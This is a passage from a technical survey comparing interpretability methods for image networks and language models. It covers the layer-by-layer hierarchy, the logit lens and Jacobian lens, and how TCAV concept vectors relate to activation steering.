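Real examples, which the 2021 results might seem to favor, have also misled researchers studying language models. In the same year, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. The sentences that most excited a neuron in one dataset seemed to share a clear theme, but those from another dataset seemed to share a different, unrelated one. According to Baeumel and colleagues, Bolukbasi's team concluded that none of these themes reflected what the neuron encodes. The illusion also appeared for combinations of neurons, so studying other directions instead of neurons would not automatically avoid it.

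For example, suppose a neuron's activation rises by 1 for each of three properties: the past tense, a number and two opposing sides. In a newspaper, the sentences that activate it most would come from match reports, such as "Arsenal beat Chelsea 2–1". In a history book, they would be about battles. Someone who saw only the newspaper would call it a football neuron, and someone who saw only the book would call it a battle neuron. Both sets of top sentences are accurate, but each dataset contains only some of the ways to combine the three properties.

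The output-based readings of Shone and Dunlap depend less on finding the right passages. A larger, more varied corpus also helps, but some triggers, such as the one for the example neuron in Pythia, are too rare to find even in hundreds of millions of tokens.

Synthesised texts don't depend on a corpus in this way, so they have a use that synthesised images mostly lacked in InceptionV1. ImageNet photographs cover what that network was trained on, but no dataset of manageable size covers everything a language model has read. A writer such as Feng's could test the football neuron on subjects that its first dataset didn't include. To find out whether the texts improve people's understanding, researchers could repeat the 2021 experiment with language. They would show participants either synthesised texts or the corpus passages that excite the neuron most, then ask which of two passages from a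 different dataset will excite it more.

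## What successive layers do

Images synthesised from InceptionV1 show edges in the first layer and, in successively deeper layers, textures, patterns, parts of objects and finally whole objects. The layers of language models seem instead to build abstract features out of word pieces and then, near the end, turn those features back into word pieces.

### From edges to objects in InceptionV1

Part of the order in a CNN follows from its design. A neuron's receptive field is the area of the photograph that can affect it at one position. In InceptionV1's first layer, the receptive field is 7 pixels wide and neighbouring positions are 2 pixels apart. A pooling layer then keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 group of positions, moving two positions at a time. Neurons in this pooling layer have receptive fields 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels wide, and their positions are 4 pixels apart. A 3 by 3 window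 on that grid is 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels across. A second pooling layer widens this to 27 pixels, with positions 8 pixels apart, so a 5 by 5 window on its output is 27 + 4 × 8 = 59 pixels across.

| Layer | Widest receptive field | What the synthesised images mostly show |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 (first) | 7 pixels | Edges |
| mixed3a (fourth) | 59 pixels | Textures |
| mixed4a (sixth) | 171 pixels | Patterns |
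| mixed4b and mixed4c | Up to the whole image | Parts of objects |
| mixed4d and mixed4e | Up to the whole image | Objects |

No neuron in the first three layers receives a patch wider than 19 pixels, so none of them can detect a dog's head that fills a 224-pixel photograph. Later layers can still detect small, simple things. The fifth layer, mixed3b, has detectors for tiny heads, object boundaries and plain colours. Its parallel branches add to this mixture because a neuron behind a 5 by 5 window receives up to 91 pixels across, and one behind a 1 by 1 window at most 59. Some simple features may be present only because InceptionV1's layers have to relay them to later ones. The labels in the table therefore describe a trend rather than a strict sequence, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert illustrated them with a few chosen neurons per layer.

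A late "object" neuron doesn't necessarily depend on an object's parts and shape. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined one object's outline with another's surface, such as a cat with elephant skin. CNNs trained on ImageNet mostly named the object that matched the surface, whereas people nearly always named the one that matched the outline. InceptionV1's design makes it easy to classify by surface, because it averages each last-layer neuron's activation over all positions before choosing a class, so a patch of elephant skin counts equally wherever it appears.

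### Grammar before meaning in BERT

Attention in a transformer can reach any word from the first layer, so the receptive field doesn't grow with depth, and any order among the layers has to come from training. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for such an order in the 24-layer version of BERT. They froze the model and trained small classifiers, called probes, to label words and phrases from its internal vectors. The eight tasks ranged from parts of speech to coreference (working out which phrases refer to the same thing). Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

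For each task, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes. The first could use only the original word vectors, the next could also use layer 1, and so on. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement from adding layer ℓ, the average depth at which the model solves the task is

Σ_ℓ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ.

Suppose a probe scores 80% on the word vectors alone, layer 1 adds 6 points, layer 2 adds 4 and layer 5 adds 2. The average layer, weighted by the points each adds, is (1 × 6 + 2 × 4 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 2. This average excludes cases the probe already gets right from the word vectors.

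Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. A second measure, how heavily a probe relied on each layer, gave the same order. The order was also the same in the 12-layer version of BERT, at similar relative depths. On the first measure, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, but the probes relied most on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think shallow cues solve many cases early and only the hard ones need the later layers.

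Individual sentences often departed from the order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city. Once they had identified Toronto as the one that was beaten, they changed the label to an organisation, the sports team. Grammar and meaning therefore overlap in BERT much as colours and small heads do in mixed3b. The evidence from probes is weaker than the evidence from InceptionV1's weights, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

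### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) ran two experiments on the layers of four GPT-2 models and four models from the open Pythia family, all small by current standards, using a million tokens of text. In one, they deleted a single layer, so the residual stream passed that point unchanged. In the other, they swapped two neighbouring layers.

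When Lad and colleagues deleted or swapped layers in language models, the models kept 72–95% of their accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers kept more. Swapping did less harm than deleting. Deleting or moving the first layer did more damage, making the model spread its prediction over a huge number of tokens. Moving the last layer did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. The researchers conclude that the first layer works more like an extension of the token vectors than like an ordinary layer.

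Residual connections make this robustness to swapping layers possible. If two layers add f and g to the stream, the normal order gives x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)), and the swapped order gives x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)). The results are equal if neither layer's output depends on what the other adds. They differ for the induction circuit, where one head has to record the preceding token before another can search those records. An average over a million tokens can hide the failure of a particular circuit, especially if other heads do the same job.

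Robustness to losing a layer has little to do with language. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a similar result, that only the first layer was crucial, and compares it with a 2016 study of image networks by Veit and colleagues. In that study, ResNets tolerated the loss of a layer other than the first, but CNNs without residual connections did not. The experiment makes little sense in InceptionV1, because removing mixed3b would give the next layer 256 input channels when its weights are sized for 480.

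Testing a model's predictions one token at a time can also understate the effect of changing its layers. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that two models with about 7 billion parameters scored zero on school mathematics problems and programming tasks after layers were deleted or inserted. If a shortened model picks the same token as the original 95% of the time, it has a 0.6% chance of reproducing a 100-token solution exactly. Many substitutions are harmless in ordinary prose, but one wrong digit can make a calculation incorrect.

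### Four stages, as read with the logit lens

The residual stream also makes it possible to read intermediate layers in words. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, every layer's output contributes directly to the score of every possible next token, because the stream is a running sum. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final step early. If h is the stream at some layer and U is the matrix that turns the last vector into token scores, it computes

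softmax(U · norm(h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the remaining layers.

Lad and colleagues combined this lens with other measurements and proposed that language models work in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins word pieces and names into units | Heads attend most to the previous five tokens |
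| Feature engineering | Builds features from the context | Probes find more information, but the logit lens moves little towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear about halfway and are most common at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover features and adjusts confidence | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

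Ensembling means that many neurons each contribute to the prediction of the next token. To test this, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a word would end in "-ing", using either one such neuron or several. Every group did better than any of its members alone, and some groups beat the model's own average accuracy.

The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and Lad and colleagues present the evidence as tentative. The halfway boundary has a further weakness, because both of its main measurements rely on the assumption that early and late layers use the same coordinates. The logit lens relies on it explicitly, and the count of prediction neurons relies on it by multiplying each neuron's output vector by U. A neuron in an early layer could strongly promote "Paris" through later layers and still not count as a prediction neuron.

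### Correcting for the layers in between

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, removes that assumption. Shone and Dunlap used it to read the outputs of neurons, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduced it for reading whole layers. Its matrix for layer ℓ, the final layer's average response to small changes there, is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t).

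The average covers every token position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and a thousand texts. The lens's output for the layer is then softmax(U · norm(J_ℓ h)). Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

A two-dimensional example shows how the logit lens and the J-lens can differ. Suppose the final layer reads "dog" from the first coordinate and "cat" from the second, but a middle layer stores "dog" as (0, 1), which later layers turn into (1, 0). At the middle layer, the logit lens scores "cat" 1 and "dog" 0. If J is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), then J times (0, 1) is (1, 0), and the J-lens correctly reads "dog". In real models the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of a model, which helps explain why the logit lens often works in earlier layers too.

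The average blurs directions that later layers use differently in different texts, and it also includes some positions that produce very noisy derivatives. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced this noise by sorting activations into clusters, estimating a separate matrix for each cluster, and giving little weight to clusters that produced poor readings. Their version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

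In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence that contained the word "crookedly". At the token "ook", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers "edly", the next piece of the word. More generally, readings were mostly noise in the first third of the model, carried lasting, abstract content from about 38% to 92% of the depth, and then matched the token the model was about to produce. Readable content therefore appeared earlier than Lad and colleagues' halfway point, though the studies used very different models.

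The J-lens's noisy readings in the early layers could be a failure of the lens, so the researchers also ran a test that didn't need it. They blended the vectors of two country names in different proportions and inserted the blend into ordinary sentences. In early layers, the model's activations moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the depth, they stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. So something does change near that depth, at least for ambiguous names. But the words that the J-lens can identify account for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations, so a layer's J-lens readings leave out most of what it contains. Much of the rest seems to be grammar and bookkeeping.

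### Back to the vocabulary

An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs categories such as "corgi", so its last layer can also be its most abstract. A language model both takes in and outputs tokens, so however abstract its middle layers are, its last layers have to predict the exact next token. That token can be a word fragment such as "edly", which reveals almost nothing about the passage.

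In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's output as a summary of a text and tested the summaries on 32 tasks, such as sorting texts by topic. For nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle. The same held for BERT and for Mamba, a language model that replaces attention with a different mechanism.

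Skean and colleagues link this to compression. In Pythia's middle layers, a text's token vectors concentrate in fewer directions, and the effect grows with model size and over the course of training. They attribute the compression to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each token from the ones before it. BERT, which predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, shows little compression, yet its middle layers also outperform its last. Like Pythia, BERT must end by predicting tokens, and that explains the middle layers' advantage better than compression does.

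### A vocabulary of a thousand classes

The logit lens is easy to adapt to a vision transformer that classifies images. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the usual method, which applies the classifier's final step to the class token after every layer. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) used a similar lens on a 24-layer vision transformer and found that the model's top choice tended to become fixed first, then its second choice, and so on. The top tokens in language models became fixed in the same order, so the last steps of a decision look similar in the two kinds of model.

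But such a lens can only return the classifier's 1,000 category names, and no ImageNet category means "curve" or "fur". Applied to a curve detector, a J-lens might return "bagel" and "car wheel", which would show what curves are evidence for but not that the detector responds to curves. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, also found that the logit lens captures little of the richness of visual representations, so they used an image generator to turn internal vectors into pictures instead.

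Within that small vocabulary, classifiers and language models have a surprising amount in common. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed a J-lens vector for each class in 19 vision transformers trained only on ImageNet labels. They then fitted a rotation to map a language model's vectors for the same words onto the vision transformers' vectors. They used about 585 class names for fitting, excluding close relatives of the test classes, and tested the rotation on 120 others. Adding the rotated vector for a held-out class to a classifier's image patches raised that class's score above almost all the others.

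A rotation preserves angles, so the two models must arrange the categories in roughly similar ways, with dogs closer to wolves than to teapots. The method can compare only things that have class names, so it doesn't show that the models agree on the rest of the hierarchy.

Layers of models trained on both images and text can be read in a larger vocabulary. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, built a J-lens that runs from the image half of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, through its language half, to the ordinary token vocabulary. They tested it on 128 photographs of 32 kinds of object. They first had to subtract the average activation over many photographs, because words such as "photo" and "image" otherwise ranked near the top for every picture. Object names became easier to read towards the end of the image half, harder at the start of the language half, and then easier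 again. The lens could also read colours and some materials from individual patches. In one scene, a potted plant read as "cup" at layer 18 and as "plant" at layer 25.

This order fits the CNN hierarchy, in which objects should become readable late. But it doesn't show that the earlier layers contain edges and textures. Their poor readings could equally come from the lens, which is noisy far from the output. The vocabulary also limits the test, because no single token means "a line at 30 degrees".

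The choice of lens can change the conclusion about where recognition happens. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a 743-billion-parameter language model, GLM-5.2, that received images through a small trained adapter while its own weights stayed fixed. On a picture of a dog on grass, the logit lens began to decode "dog" from the dog's patches only in the middle layers, which suggested that the language model was doing the recognition. The J-lens decoded "dog" from those patches, and "grass" from the grass, from layer 12. The image encoder and the adapter had apparently done most of the recognition, and the language model was mainly converting the result into its own coordinates. The cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token rose from 0.02 at the start to 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77.

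### Vision transformers between the two

Vision transformers form features in much the same order as CNNs. The circuit that runs from colour contrasts to lines, curves and round shapes appears in a vision transformer even though attention could connect distant patches from the first layer. Growing receptive fields therefore can't be the only reason that simple features come first. Detecting round shapes requires detecting curves first, whatever the architecture. The early layers may also do something like detokenization, because patch edges split lines and curves just as token boundaries split "Dursley".

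Vision transformers, like language models, tolerate deletion and reordering of their middle layers. Lad and colleagues note that Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found this in vision transformers in 2021. ResNets also tolerate deletion, so this tolerance probably comes from the residual connections that all three kinds of model have.

Whether the last layers move away from abstract features seems to depend on how the model was trained. Skean and colleagues trained probes to classify ImageNet photographs from each layer of five vision transformers. In four of them, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, predicts an image patch by patch, much as a language model predicts text. Its accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where it showed the same compression as Pythia.

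Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training causes the pattern in both images and text. AIM is good evidence that images don't prevent it, but the other four models are a weaker comparison than they seem. One had learned from labelled images, so its last layer was bound to do well on a classification test. Another, MAE, fills in hidden patches using a separate decoder, which researchers normally discard before they use the model. The layer treated as MAE's last is therefore closer to the middle of the trained network.

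BEiT is the hardest case to explain. It learns by predicting hidden parts of an image, much as BERT learns by predicting hidden words, but BEiT's last layer performed best and BERT's did not. The difference may come from the tests, since BEiT was tested on identifying the main object in a photograph and BERT on 32 different uses of text. It may also come from what the models predict. BEiT predicts codes that another network assigns to whole image patches, and these may be more closely related to the content of a picture than a word piece such as "edly" is to the meaning of a sentence.

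## Concept vectors, from testing image classifiers to steering language models

A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activation space that researchers find using examples with and without a concept. The network doesn't need a word for the concept, so concept vectors can show whether an image classifier represents stripes or redness, which the logit lens and the J-lens can't. Researchers first used these vectors to measure which concepts affect an image classifier's decisions. In language models, they usually add the vectors to the activations to change what the model writes, which is called steering.

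### Stripes and the zebra class

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher would take four steps:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and record one layer's activations for each.
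2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's boundary is flat. The vector v of length 1 that points straight out of it on the striped side is the concept activation vector.
3. For each photograph of a zebra, compute how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move along v. If h is the activation vector and f(h) is the score that the rest of the network computes from it, this rate is the directional derivative S = ∇f(h) · v.
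4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. This share is the TCAV score.

For example, if the gradient ∇f(h) is (0.5, 0) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S is 0.3. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on the size of S. If S were 0.001 for 90 photographs and −5 for the other ten, the score would be 0.9, although the average S would be about −0.5.

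Tests with concept vectors showed that stripes mattered to how InceptionV1 and a later version of it classified zebras, as did red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The tests also exposed biases, such as a strong influence of the concept "female" on the class "apron". Thirty pictures of each concept were enough to show that arms mattered more than other concepts to the class "dumbbell". This agreed with earlier synthesised images of dumbbells, which included an attached arm.

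### Vectors from random photographs

The procedure returns a vector for any set of examples, even if they have nothing in common. InceptionV1's layer mixed3b has 480 channels at 28 × 28 positions, and TCAV treats each of these 376,320 values as a separate coordinate. With so many coordinates, a flat boundary can almost always separate 30 photographs from 30 others, even if both sets were chosen at random.

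Kim and colleagues therefore trained each concept's classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They kept the concept only if its average TCAV score differed significantly from 0.5. If both sets of photographs were random, v would be equally likely to point either way. Reversing v turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3, so the scores should average 0.5. The test removed a vector for dots that had scored highly for zebras in layer mixed4a.

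With 500 runs, however, even a very small difference from 0.5 can be statistically significant. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is 0.009, and an average of 0.53 is significant. The concept photographs also stay the same in every run, so if most of the striped things in them stand on grass, all 500 vectors point partly towards grass, and the test can't detect this. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes the test as a comparison with the scores of random vectors, which at least shows how far from 0.5 the score of an arbitrary vector can be.

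### An eye-disease model and a test with known answers

Kim and colleagues also tested a model that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors use to diagnose that grade and low for a sign with no diagnostic value. For grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a kind of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. This matched a known fault of the model, which often gave grade 1 eyes a grade of 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight, but TCAV can't do this because it only measures the model.

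Nobody knows for certain which concepts such a model uses, so the researchers also built a case where they could check the answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that still classified these correctly must have been using the image. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely followed the networks' accuracy on this test. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification, identified the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

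### Adding the vector to a language model

Steering replaces the activation vector h with h + αv while the model runs, where v is the concept vector and α sets the strength. Researchers rarely find v with a classifier. The quickest method is to compare two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-2 XL on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" residual-stream activations from the "Love" ones, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed a new prompt. The model normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it wrote a declaration of love.

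With more examples, researchers can use a difference of means:

v = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it).

The subtraction matters because all activations share a large component. Suppose the average activation is (10, 1) for texts about love and (10, 0) for other texts. The two kinds of text differ in the direction (0, 1), but the first average points 84 degrees away from it, so adding that average would mostly add what every text already has. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) deals with this by subtracting the average activation over a sample of the model's training text. Turner and colleagues ran into the same problem when adding the "Love" activations had no useful effect until they subtracted those for "Hate".

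### TCAV as a very small steering step

For a small α, the effect of steering on any score f is approximately

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α · (∇f(h) · v).

The quantity in brackets is S, the directional derivative that TCAV computes. TCAV therefore tests whether steering slightly towards stripes would raise the zebra score. In a language model, f could be the score of "wonderful" as the next token minus the score of "terrible". If S is 0.3 and α is 2, the predicted change in f is 0.6.

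The prediction fails once the step is long enough to switch a later neuron on or off. As an invented example, let f(h) = 0.5h₁ − 0.5 · ReLU(h₂ − 1), with h = (1, 0.2) and v = (0.6, 0.8):

| α | Predicted change in f | Actual change in f |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.4 | −0.4 |

Beyond α = 1, the second neuron starts to fire, and it eventually reverses the effect. The opposite error is also possible. If f(h) = ReLU(h₁ − 2) and h₁ is 1, the derivative is zero, so TCAV measures no sensitivity, but a long enough step still raises f.

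The steps used in steering are often very large. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, for example, worked when scaled to nearly ten times the length of the activations it was added to. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it. If the vector is at right angles to the original activations, rescaling shrinks the prompt's own contribution to 1/√101, or about a tenth, of its former size. A gradient measured at the original activations provides very little information about the effect of such a large step.

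The formula also covers only one prediction. When a model writes a paragraph, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small change in one token's score can change all the text that follows. A positive TCAV score is therefore a poor predictor of whether the same vector will steer the model well.

### Shared ancestors

TCAV and steering are mathematically similar, but steering did not develop solely from TCAV. Kim and colleagues cite work on word-vector arithmetic, linear classifiers trained on activations, and image generators in which moving along a direction changes an attribute of the picture. Turner and colleagues also name word vectors and image generators as forerunners, including 2016 work that added smiles to generated faces, but they do not cite TCAV. The earlier language-model research they cite includes a 2022 study by Subramani and colleagues, who found steering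 vectors by gradient descent.

A third method, inference-time intervention, appeared independently in 2023. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find attention heads whose activations differ between true and false statements, then shifted those activations towards the true side. Of the early steering methods, this one has the procedure most like TCAV's, because it also starts with a trained classifier.

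In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) cite TCAV in a list of studies that found concepts as directions in image networks. They also cite image generators in the same passage, and they discuss word vectors and Turner's work. Their method asks a language model to consider how much of a concept, such as honesty, a text contains, and fits a linear model to the resulting activations. It raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. The citation shows that they knew of TCAV, but not that their method came from it. TCAV has continued to develop separately, most recently with the general framework proposed in *α-TCAV* (2026).

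### How well steering works

Turner and colleagues got mixed results. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2 XL's continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. A vector for love minus hate was less reliable. It raised the share of positive continuations from 41.7% to 66.9% when Llama 3 continued negative film reviews, but the text became about 2.5 times as hard for a second language model to predict, which suggests it was less fluent. In the other direction, the share of negative continuations of positive reviews rose only from 13.8% to 26.8%. Vectors for anger and for moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome worked on GPT-2 XL but failed on an older 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Turner and colleagues published only the most convincing of three continuations for each vector, and left out one of their twelve vectors because its results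 were weak.

*AxBench* (2025) gave the field a common test and found that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs). This was disappointing because researchers had hoped to use SAE features as ready-made steering vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly reverse the result. When they selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, SAEs came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that the benchmark uses as a reference. The poor scores may have come more from choosing the wrong features than from the features themselves. But supervised selection gives up part of the original appeal of SAEs, which was that they find features without labels. Other SAE methods combine many features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tests vectors built from 100 to 1,500 features in Gemma 2 2B, so a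 successful vector doesn't show that any one feature represents the concept.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the difference of means to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure starts from a plain description of a trait and extracts the vector automatically. A negative α suppresses the trait, which can help if fine-tuning has accidentally changed a model's character. The vector can also be used to monitor how strongly the trait is present. Researchers later extracted two vectors for each of the Big Five personality dimensions, one for each end, and combined them to control several traits at once.

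Steering may change how a model describes its character without changing what it does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same vectors at the same strength while four open models either answered questionnaires about risk or performed tasks that involved risk. They compared nine ways of extracting the vectors. The directions that controlled the models' questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that controlled their behaviour. Someone who checked a "cautious" vector only by questionnaire could therefore think it had made the model safer when its choices had hardly changed.

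### Neurons as steering vectors

An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so Shone and Dunlap describe it as a steering vector that the context switches on. They used the output vectors of selected neurons to steer open models, with no training or labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons using the passages that activated each neuron, its automated description and its J-lens reading.

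These vectors steered language models about as well as trained methods did. The same approach was less successful at detecting harmful text. Neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though generally better than keyword search.

Treating neurons as steering vectors also links steering to editing weights. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B by changing its MLP output weights, and many people took this as a new kind of programming. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, a post from a group at UC San Diego, shows that the edit amounts to steering. Changing a weight matrix W to W + vsᵀ changes its output for an input a from Wa to

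Wa + (s · a)v,

so the edited layer adds the fixed vector v with a strength s · a that depends on the input. Astra had noticed that the small model kept repeating itself, and it built the direction from short texts with and without repetition. The group improved the edit further by training s.

The website *Neuron Persona Library* steered Qwen3-8B with the output vector of each of its neurons, in both directions, while the model answered the question "Who are you?". In 34,220 of 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. One neuron's vector made it say that it was a smallpox virus. The first push for each neuron was 1.25 times as long as the typical residual-stream vector, and the site reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. Such pushes show what a vector can do to the model, not what the neuron does in ordinary text. Under strong pushes, about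 a third of replies changed when only the batching of prompts changed, although 536 of 580 clear personas persisted across three different batchings.

### When a stronger push means something else

Much of this work assumes that a longer step along a concept's direction means more of the same concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both assumptions. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of these tasks is writing negative text. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer towards separate tasks when used alone but towards an unrelated third task when added together.

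A few ReLUs are enough to produce the first effect. If a is the distance moved along v, the expression

ReLU(a − 1) − 2 · ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3)

is 0 up to a = 1, rises to 1 at a = 2, and is 0 again from a = 3 onwards. Four such combinations with peaks at different distances would let one direction trigger four behaviours. TCAV would miss all of them, because it measures only the slope at the starting point, which here is zero.

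Hewitt trained his vectors to behave this way, so concept vectors found from examples might not. He replies to this objection that trained vectors generally steer better than differences of means, and that averages of activations are not obviously more natural. But a vector that steers well doesn't have to resemble anything the model uses when it processes ordinary text. The experiments prove that directions with this behavior exist, and Hewitt accepts that other directions may be truly linear. The results give researchers a good reason to test a vector at every strength they intend to use, and to test combinations of persona vectors separately from the single vectors.

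Steering in a straight line doesn't suit some concepts because the model arranges them along a curve. Goodfire found that Llama-3.1 8B arranges the days of the week roughly in a circle when answering questions such as which day is five days after Sunday. On a perfect circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, which is almost the distance between neighbouring days (0.87). A path along the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

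### Correlated concepts and the choice of examples

Related concepts usually have related vectors. If the vectors for two concepts have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding 5 units of one also moves the activations 3 units along the other. Kim and colleagues saw this with brown and black hair, and suggested contrasting such concepts with each other instead of with random photographs. For example, to separate stripes from other textures, they used pictures of dots and meshes as negative examples.

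Steering studies use the same remedy. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) builds a vector for each language by contrasting it with all the other languages in the study. At the layers where this works best, vectors for languages in the same family still correlate, so steering towards one language may also favour related ones. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a small SAE on a collection of steering vectors, so that each becomes a sum of a few shared components. As with any SAE, researchers still have to work out what each component means.

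A concept vector also captures whatever else its examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because the photographs of CEOs showed suits. Similarly, *AxBench* creates its examples by asking a language model to work a concept into its response even if the result is not fully coherent, so a vector made from them could push a model towards odd writing as well as towards the concept. But artificial examples can also help, because they vary less in other ways. ZhiW found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers.

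The choice of layer matters in both kinds of network. *Explaining Explainability* reports that vectors for the same concept in different layers of an image network have different effects, and recommends testing several layers. In GPT-2 XL, the love vector worked best at layer 6, and a vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23.

A TCAV vector can also depend on where the concept appeared in the example images, because it has separate values for each part of the image. *Explaining Explainability* recommends plotting these values to check for this. A steering vector for a language model usually doesn't depend on position in this way, but researchers must choose which tokens to add it to. Turner and colleagues added theirs at the start of the prompt and found that changing the last position broke the model's grammar. The mean-centring study always used the last position.

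### Vectors that detect a concept without controlling it

The best direction for recognising a concept can be a bad direction for steering. Suppose stripes raise the first of two activations by 1, while brightness raises both by the same varying amount. The best detector subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the brightness, so its vector is (0.71, −0.71). Steering along this vector also lowers the second activation, which stripes do not affect. If the striped and random photographs are equally bright on average, the difference between their mean activations is (1, 0), which is the change that stripes cause.

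TCAV has the same weakness because it uses the classifier's vector. For example, a class for dark objects might have a score that depends only on the second activation and rises as that activation falls. S would then be positive for every photograph, so stripes would get a perfect TCAV score of 1 even though they do not affect the class. The significance test would not detect this, because the result would be the same in every run.

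Even features that seem to describe the same thing can differ in how they affect a model's output. A study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions, where only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a given prompt. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features all seemed to be about blue. A closer look at the texts that activated them and at their effects on later features revealed differences, and one of the three was not specific to blue.

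### Safeguards kept and dropped

TCAV's comparison with random examples applies only partly to steering language models. Turner and colleagues tried random vectors of the same length as their anger vector. At the lowest strength, the random vectors had no visible effect on the text but shifted the model's next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. A large shift is therefore not evidence that a vector represents a concept, and researchers have to check that the change is the expected one.

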